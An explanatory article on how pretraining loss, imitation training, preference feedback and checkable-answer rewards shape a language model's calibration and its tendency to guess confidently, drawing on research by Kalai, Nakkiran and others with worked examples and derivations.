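# How feedback on predicted words shapes a language model's sense of right and wrong answers, and why it favours confident guesses

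## How training tells a language model that it was right or wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are built on large language models. Developers start with an untrained neural network, show it an enormous amount of text and adjust it according to how well it predicted each piece. Later they adjust it again according to the quality of its complete answers. Both rounds score the model's output, and what scores well affects how the finished model handles a question it cannot reliably answer.

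*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model guessing confidently. On 11 May 2025, the researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with a day and month "if you know". In three attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", each time without expressing any doubt. All three answers were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

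### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches the model as D/EEP/SEE/K. Receiving four tokens instead of eight letters may be part of the reason DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, counted two or three Ds in the word instead of one. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest.

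The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

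The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Suppose a model gives "03" a probability of 0.10 as the day, the hyphen a probability of 1, and "07" a probability of 0.04 as the month. The reply "03-07" then has a probability of 0.004, or one in 250. If the model samples that reply, the user sees a definite date, without the uncertainty that was in the distribution. A model whose probability is spread thinly across the calendar would probably give three different dates in three attempts, though three draws are too few to prove that its probability is spread this way.

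### One update in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The biggest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

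For example, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary is given the text "The capital of Australia is". It assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Canberra", the next word in the document, and 0.50 to "Sydney".

Training corrects each word's score by moving it against the slope of the loss. In terms of the scores $z$, the loss is $-z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $y$ is the word that came next. Its slope with respect to the score of any word $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ came next and $p_k$ otherwise. A step size of 1, applied directly to the scores, gives the following numbers.

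| Word | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.56 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 |

The loss drops from 1.20 to 0.58. The four slopes add up to zero, so the score of the actual next word rises by as much as the other three scores fall in total, and the wrong word with the highest probability falls most. In a real model, the program changes the billions of internal weights that produce the scores, taking far smaller steps and averaging over many positions at once.

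Now suppose the same sentence appears on a web page that wrongly continues it with "Sydney". Starting from the same probabilities, the slope for "Sydney" is −0.50 and the slope for "Canberra" is +0.30, so the update makes the true answer less likely. The arithmetic is the same as before because "correct" in pretraining means only "this token came next". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research for general readers, also notes that pretraining text has no "true/false" labels on its statements. The model learns that Canberra is the capital because most texts name it as the capital.

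Training treats "I don't know" like any other text. Its tokens gain probability where an author wrote them and lose probability where the author wrote something else, and encyclopaedias seldom follow "was born on" with "I don't know". The loss does discourage misplaced certainty in the model's probabilities, because it grows without limit as the probability of the actual next token approaches zero. Statisticians call this kind of loss a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

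About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, generated by the team's own data pipelines. For those tokens, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what a machine wrote.

### From single tokens to whole answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "base model" for the model that pretraining produces and "post-training" for the techniques that refine it afterwards. A base model continues text, which is of limited use to someone who wants a question answered. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and developers can signal that it did well in several quite different ways.

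Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same calculation as pretraining to teach the model to predict example answers to prompts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, shows the two objectives side by side. Both sum the log-probability of each next token, but the imitation objective leaves out the prompt's tokens. Whoever wrote the example therefore determines which answer counts as right. The model gets credit for predicting "I don't know" if the writer gave that answer, and for predicting a date if the writer looked one up, whether or not anything in its pretraining supports that date.

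A language model can give better answers even as it gets worse at matching example answers word for word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's assistants, from the base model GPT-3. The team used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. After one pass through these, the models had begun to overfit, meaning that their token-level score on examples held back from training was getting worse. But further passes improved the ratings people gave to the models' answers, and the team trained for sixteen passes.

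In preference feedback, people judge whole answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team then trained a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt with one number. Its loss is $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores for the preferred and the rejected answer and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%.

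The reward model then takes the labellers' place. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a policy gradient update makes the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to the reward. A penalty at each token keeps the model close to its state after imitation training. Labellers do not always agree (InstructGPT's agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the reward model's score is an estimate of a divided opinion. Developers can also reuse an existing reward model instead of collecting new judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a public one for open-ended requests that no automatic check can grade.

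At this stage, the score for "I don't know" depends on the labellers' preferences. OpenAI had instructed its labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned to score hedged answers higher. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Labellers with different instructions might well have given that answer a lower score.

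For mathematics, code and other tasks with a definite result, a program can check the model's answers. The model writes an answer, and the program compares the final result with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this method. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses +1 and −1 instead.

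The exact reward values matter less than they seem to, because common algorithms subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one question, with two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each of the other six with −0.25. If a right answer earns +1 and everything else earns −1, the results are +1.5 and −0.5, which are twice as large. In both cases the update discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, so guessing can earn a higher reward than abstaining but never a lower one.

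Every token in the attempt receives the same reward. If a faulty step happens to lead to the right result, training therefore strengthens it along with the sound steps and any words like "certainly". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, also notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so even a reward designed to favour "I don't know" has no effect on a model that never writes it.

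| Stage | Source of the judgement | Unit | What "I don't know" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text itself | Each token | Credit only where those words came next |
| Imitation training | Example answers | Each token of the answer | Credit only where the example contains it |
| Preference feedback | People's or models' preferences, usually through a reward model | Whole answer | More or less than a guess, depending on the judges |
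| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | An automatic check | Whole answer | Usually the same as a wrong answer |

Lambert and colleagues ran the later stages in the order of the table, but other developers skip or reorder them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from imitation to checkable rewards. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous check, and its developers wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training. The K2 Team first used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of its largest model for five areas, then merged them and finished with imitation. One of the five areas was "instruction following with abstention", so the last cell of the table describes a common choice by developers, not a requirement.

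The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers alternate between training and testing a model until the results meet their specifications. Test scores used this way also influence the model, although developers don't compute updates from them.

### Calibration, abstention and hallucination

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues apply this idea, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, to language models. If a model is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers to which it gave a probability of 0.7 should be right. Calibration can only be judged over a collection of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It doesn't require much knowledge. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for every stranger's birthday is close to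 perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for finding out when anyone was born.

Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty, whether by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. It does not include refusing a dangerous request. For questions with one right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. These categories are deliberately coarse, and a hedged answer such as "I would guess the third of July" doesn't fit naturally into any of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* article that tests should be able to handle such phrases.

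They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Others use the word for any output that lacks support in the training data or contradicts the user's prompt. The narrower sense suits a discussion of confident guessing because it excludes wrong answers that the model presented as uncertain.

"Confident" can describe three things: the probability a model assigns to an answer, the certainty it expresses in words, and its choice to answer at all. These can differ. In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 answered each time without qualification, though the probability it assigned to each date may have been tiny. A model could also assign an answer a probability of 0.95 and still write "I'm not sure, but". Models assign probabilities to particular strings of tokens, so the probability of a single claim is divided among "03-07", "3 July" and "July 3rd".

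Each training signal affects some kinds of confidence more than others. Next-token loss acts directly on the probabilities, while a labeller reacts to the wording. An automatic check of only the final result gives a correct answer the same reward whether it is hedged or bold. Improving one kind of confidence therefore may not improve another, and a study that measures only one kind can't establish what happens to the others.

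### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical work starts from a scoring rule and derives the behaviour that would earn the best score. Its results hold for any model that meets the assumptions, whatever its size, which is especially useful because models change every few months. But theory cannot show how closely a particular network approaches that optimum, or whether the assumptions fit real text and questions.

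To learn whether a signal causes a behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ in that signal and as little else as possible. This is expensive, so many such experiments use small models, and their results may not apply to large ones. Open releases make the work easier. Lambert and colleagues published their models as they stood after each stage of post-training, and *K2-Horizon* includes 380 intermediate checkpoints and two pairs of models trained on identical batches of data.

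Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that measuring a model's honesty would require comparing its output with its "belief" about the right answer, which they saw no way to read. Researchers now address this difficulty by training probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that activity. To find out whether the information affects the words the model produces, researchers have to intervene in the network.

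Released models are the ones people use, and anyone with access can test them. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Both answered nearly the same share correctly. These figures do not identify the cause of the difference, because the two models may differ in their data, their rewards and much else, and outsiders can rarely find out how. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on a leading public chatbot ranking had publicly released post-training data.

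## What theory says about scoring each predicted word

A training program can score a model's prediction of the next word in more than one way. Pretraining uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Reinforcement learning could instead have the model pick a word and give it a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Both methods use the same text and reward the same event, but they favour different predictions. The model gets its best average log score by giving each word a probability equal to its true frequency in that context, while it gets its best average match reward by always picking the most likely word.

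### Honest probabilities and all-or-nothing bets

Suppose "a cup of" continues with "tea" in 60% of documents and with "coffee" in the other 40%. If a model gives probability $p$ to "tea" and $1-p$ to "coffee", its expected log score is $0.6 \ln p + 0.4 \ln(1-p)$. The slope, $0.6/p - 0.4/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.6$, so the expected score is highest when the model's probability equals the true frequency.

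The model picks "tea" with probability $p$ and "coffee" with probability $1-p$. "Tea" is right 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, so the expected match reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, a straight line that is highest at $p = 1$.

The table also shows the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the word that came next, 0 for every other word). Lower is better for the log loss and the Brier score, and higher is better for the match reward.

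| Probability of "tea" | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.660 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.784 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.800 | 0.600 |

The same holds for a full vocabulary. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that the expected log loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the true distribution and the model's that is zero only when they are identical. The expected match reward is $\sum_k q_k p_k$, where $q_k$ is the true frequency of word $k$ and $p_k$ the model's probability. This is a weighted average of the true frequencies, so its maximum is the largest of them, reached when the model puts all its probability on the most likely word. The match reward is therefore not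 a proper scoring rule, whereas the log and Brier scores are strictly proper, meaning that the true distribution is their only optimum.

Training follows the slope of each score, and the slopes also differ. Averaged over many documents, the log score pushes the model's raw score for "tea" by $0.6 - p$, which is positive below 0.6 and negative above it. The match reward pushes it by $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is positive all the way to certainty. If the true frequencies were 51% and 49%, the match reward's push would be ten times weaker but would still lead towards certainty. Xie and colleagues argue that, with the reinforcement learning algorithms in common use, even a slight advantage ends in near-certainty when repeated over many updates. A penalty for drifting from a reference model stops this process early. If the reference model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the penalty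 weight is 0.1, the best probability for "tea" is 0.92.

The match reward favours the word most likely to be right. Always choosing "tea" is right 60% of the time, while sampling from the honest distribution is right only 52% of the time. But the model loses the information that "coffee" was nearly as likely, which it would need to tell an uncertain choice from a safe one.

### What certainty about an unknown birthday costs

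If a model has no way of knowing a stranger's birthday, all 365 dates are equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a log loss of $\ln 365 = 5.90$ nats whichever date is right (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). Another model that puts 90% on 3 July and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other 364 dates loses only 0.11 nats if the birthday is 3 July, but $\ln 3640 = 8.20$ nats otherwise. Since it is wrong in 364 cases out of 365, its expected loss is about 8.18 nats, so its unfounded certainty adds about 2.3 nats per stranger.

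With a match reward, both models earn 1/365 on average, and so does a model that is completely certain of 3 July. The reward therefore does not discourage baseless certainty. If weak evidence raises the chance of one date to 1 in 300, the best policy is to assign all the probability to that date, even though it will be wrong 299 times out of 300.

The log score therefore discourages unfounded confidence in the probabilities. But sampling from probabilities that accurately reflect a model's uncertainty still produces false dates, and Kalai and colleagues have proved a lower bound on how often such errors must occur.

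### Next-token training as reinforcement learning

Ordinary next-token training is itself a kind of reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived this for imitation training, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derived it for pretraining. If $y$ is the word that came next, the log score changes the model in the direction

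$$\nabla \ln p_y = \sum_a p_a \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y]}{p_a} \cdot \nabla \ln p_a .$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient, averaged over the words $a$ that the model might sample. The fraction in the middle is the reward, which is $1/p_a$ if the sampled word is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Only the term for $y$ remains, and its two probabilities cancel.

The reward for a match is therefore larger when the model gave the word a lower probability. A word with a probability of 0.01 would turn up in one sample out of 100 and receive a reward of 100. A word with a probability of 0.5 would turn up in half of the samples and receive a reward of 2 each time. On average, both have the same influence on the update.

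A reward of 1 for every match removes this compensation. For the toy model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, the slopes become 0.30 times as large as under log loss, going from −0.70 to −0.21 for "Canberra" and from +0.50 to +0.15 for "Sydney". If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.01, they would be 100 times smaller than under log loss. The model therefore learns quickly from matches that already had a moderate probability, but very little from unlikely ones.

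The equivalence applies to one position at a time. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that the preceding text still comes from the training example. In reinforcement learning on whole answers, the model continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

### Experiments that change the reward for a match

Wu, Zhou and colleagues regard the factor $1/p$ as a defect. It makes updates very large where the example contains words to which the model gave a low probability, and they suspect that this leads the model to memorise rare details. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which leaves a reward of 1 for every match. They trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary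 imitation training and to 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The probabilities moved much as the theory suggests. Ordinary training mainly raised the low probabilities of tokens in the training examples. Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushed token probabilities towards both extremes, and the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly commas and words such as "the" and "let". On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, ordinary training raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain that their method reinforces predictions that already have a high probability. An unfamiliar fact starts with a low probability, which a reward of 1 barely raises.

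*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) places both scores in one family of losses, $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability of the right word. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the log loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, so minimising it maximises expected accuracy. Li and colleagues note that Dynamic Fine-Tuning is essentially this case. For values in between, the best probabilities are proportional to the true frequencies raised to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$, so raising $\alpha$ exaggerates the model's preference for the likelier word. In the tea example, that word's best probability rises from 0.60 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

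Which loss gave better accuracy depended on what the model had already learned. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81, and training with $1-p$ gave 36.5% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for the log loss. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses did about equally well. On puzzles with large letters made of text characters, where the average was about 0.01, the log loss did better. Li and colleagues also tried a log loss that left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. It reached 38.2% on the mathematics benchmarks, so much of the gain probably comes from skipping improbable tokens.

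Wu, Wang and colleagues changed the reward during pretraining, in models with between 1 billion and 20 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. One version gave a reward somewhat larger than $1/p$ for a match, and another gave a somewhat smaller one. The larger reward made the predictions more concentrated and the smaller one made them more spread out, though all versions reached similar log losses on the text. After further training with rewards for checkable mathematics answers, the models with more concentrated predictions solved more problems. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) actually samples candidate words during imitation training, giving a reward of 1 for the word in the example and a smaller fixed reward for any other. Because every miss gets the same smaller reward, the best strategy is still to always choose the most likely word.

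Gains on these benchmarks are a good reason for a developer to prefer a sharper reward in mathematics. But the benchmarks only count correct answers, so they can't show whether answers given a probability of 0.9 are still correct nine times in ten.

### A small correction that makes the match reward proper

A reinforcement learner can be paid for matches and still end up with honest probabilities if the reward takes the model's own probability into account. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, a design paper from the company Softplan, give the short proof, crediting the observation to the author of an open-source project. Let $c_a$ be 1 if option $a$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let the reward for choosing $a$ be $c_a - p_a$. The average update is then

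$$\sum_a p_a (c_a - p_a) \nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a) \nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2} \nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2 ,$$

which is half the update that would lower the Brier score directly.

In the tea example, a model with $p = 0.9$ gets an average reward of $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ when it picks "tea" and $0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3$ when it picks "coffee". Training moves probability towards "coffee" until $p = 0.6$, where both average rewards are zero. A plain match reward doesn't subtract the model's probability for the word it picked, so "tea" gets a higher reward on average than "coffee" whatever the value of $p$.

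Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward. Their training data includes the correct option for every question, so they can compute the Brier score directly and avoid sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when only the outcome of the model's chosen option is known. They add the log loss because it corrects confident mistakes strongly, and keep the Brier score because it never exceeds 2, which stops a few mislabelled examples from dominating. They expect a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise to produce overconfident models. Other researchers have added Brier terms to the reward for whole answers.

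### Reasoning before each word

In two methods that apply reinforcement learning to next-token prediction, the model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next word of a document. The methods use different rewards, which makes them a natural comparison for the theory.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version Reinforcement Pre-Training. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what might follow and makes one prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, training began with a finished reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model was used to filter out positions that were easy to predict, and the model being trained made eight attempts at each remaining position.

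On problems held back from training, the new model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly at positions above the lowest difficulty threshold and 23.8% at the hardest ones. The original model got 41.6% and 20.4% right when it chose its most likely token without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it got only 3.3% and 1.4% right, so much of what the model learned in training was how to do this unfamiliar task. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

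*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, uses the log score instead. This NVIDIA-led project compares two probabilities for the word that actually came next. The model computes the first after generating its reasoning, and a slowly updated copy of the model computes the second without any reasoning. The reward is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second, so it is positive only if the reasoning made the actual word more probable. Averaged over the possible next words, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss from the reasoning.

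The two rewards can have opposite effects on the same reasoning. Suppose a model correctly gives "tea" a 60% chance, then writes an argument that raises this to 90% without any new evidence. Under RLP's reward, it gains 0.41 if "tea" follows and loses 1.39 if "coffee" follows, an average loss of 0.31. Under Reinforcement Pre-Training, the same argument raises the chance of a match from 52% to 58%, so training encourages it. Dong and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so nothing in their objective limits this increase in confidence.

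RLP also raised the average accuracy of the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. After identical post-training, the RLP model still led, 42.5% to 39.9%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report that RLP beat Reinforcement Pre-Training by nearly 4% on this model, though they developed RLP themselves.

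The main results for both methods are accuracies, which don't show how the methods affect calibration. Measuring that effect would require sampling many pieces of reasoning at each position and comparing how often the model predicts each word with how often that word comes next. The theory suggests that Reinforcement Pre-Training would make a model overconfident. The prediction for RLP is less clear, despite its log score, because its updates apply only to the tokens of the reasoning and training includes no ordinary next-token loss, so nothing directly corrects the final probabilities.

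### From calibrated words to calibrated answers

The log score encourages honest probabilities for tokens, but someone who asks a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how calibration on tokens could carry over to meanings, and test the explanation.

They measure confidence by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model is calibrated over meanings, its most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where it has this level of confidence.

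Suppose a base model fails this test because its top answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. An easy way to improve it is to multiply the probability of every phrasing of the top answer by 0.64 on all those questions, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the average log loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based on its confidence in its top answer, would reduce its log loss.

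They then assume that pretraining has found every improvement that was easy to learn. They can't prove this for real language models, although earlier theoretical work supports a related claim about somewhat simpler cases. The assumption is modest, because a small model may be bad at predicting geographical facts, and so have a high loss, even after pretraining has made every easy improvement.

How easy the adjustment is depends on how the model produces an answer. It has to start reducing the chance of a "Paris" answer with the first token. If that token is "Paris", the answer is already determined, so the token's probability should be multiplied by 0.64. If it is "Rome", its probability should stay the same before rescaling. If it is "The", and 70% of the continuations lead to Paris, the right factor is 0.75. The model therefore needs to estimate, at each token, how likely it is to end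 up giving each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find it.

The practical condition is that the model can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to know the correct answer, only what it is likely to say. Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions from this:

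- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Reinforcement learning and other post-training without a proper scoring rule can break calibration, because the link between loss and calibration no longer holds.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often can't tell where its reasoning will lead before it begins.

They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

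Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers, however poor they are.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To narrow down the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with imitation training, and one with imitation training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. As Xie and colleagues explain, its loss depends only on how far each answer's probability has moved from that of the starting model, so it doesn't tie the final probabilities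 to any real frequency. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Three models from one family are weak evidence, but Xie and colleagues found that the effect can be reversed. When they applied imitation training to Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Their training data covered the same seven tasks as their tests, which makes such a large improvement easier to achieve.

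Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it appeared in a much smaller share of the 50 attempts than its accuracy would justify. The same base models were calibrated when they answered the same kinds of problem immediately. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones. The theory gives a reason for calibration to fail in these cases, but it doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

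Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The model was best calibrated where this prediction came closest to the real distribution. The experiment covered one model family and one set of mathematics problems, so it supports the proposed condition but does not show that the condition holds generally.

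The results apply to confidence measured by repeated sampling, and don't show that a model will state a sensible percentage when asked how confident it is. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining text and that their correct answers follow the same pattern as the answers in that text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a model that accurately reproduces what people write will often be confidently wrong.

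When training stops also matters. Image classifiers also learn from log loss, but they are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training for accuracy after the loss on new examples has begun to rise. Language model developers usually watch that loss during pretraining and stop before it rises. Imitation training sometimes continues past that point, as it did in InstructGPT's sixteen passes.

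## Why a well-calibrated predictor still states falsehoods

A model with no information about a stranger's birthday predicts best by giving all 365 dates the same probability. These probabilities are well calibrated, but a program that samples from them shows the user a single date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Predicting text and making statements are different tasks, although a model can use the same probabilities for both. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should give such sentences a reasonable probability, because people do write them and "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna". If a program uses the same probabilities to write new sentences of this kind, most of them will be false.

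A model can avoid falsehoods by always writing "I don't know", or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but either way it would be bad at predicting new text. A model that perfectly copied the true distribution of text would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impractically large amount of data. It is harder to determine whether a model that predicts well after training on a limited amount of text has to make errors. Kalai and colleagues approached this question by relating text generation to a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid.

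### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of errors. They assume the training text contains no errors, so the model cannot have copied its errors from there. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the texts in $E$.

They then set up a test with the question "Is it valid?" Half of the items come from the same source as the training text and are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. A language model can take this test without further training. An item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The main theorem links the two kinds of mistake:

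$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among all the errors. The model therefore produces errors above the threshold at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

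Below the threshold, the wrong verdicts are on valid texts. Suppose these make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, since there are no more than $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the 30% is errors, again about twice the 15%.

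The theorem covers any system that learns to match a distribution of texts, whether or not it writes one word at a time. Writing word by word can force a model to guess, since a model that has begun with "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date, but the theorem's account of hallucination doesn't depend on this.

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is at least 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result that holds for as few as two options.

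### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The term $\delta$ measures calibration at a single threshold. Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold, but only 60% of real text does. We can adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $s$ is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$, so a smaller $s$ would reduce the loss. The best value is 0.64, which lowers the model's share to 60%, the same as real text.

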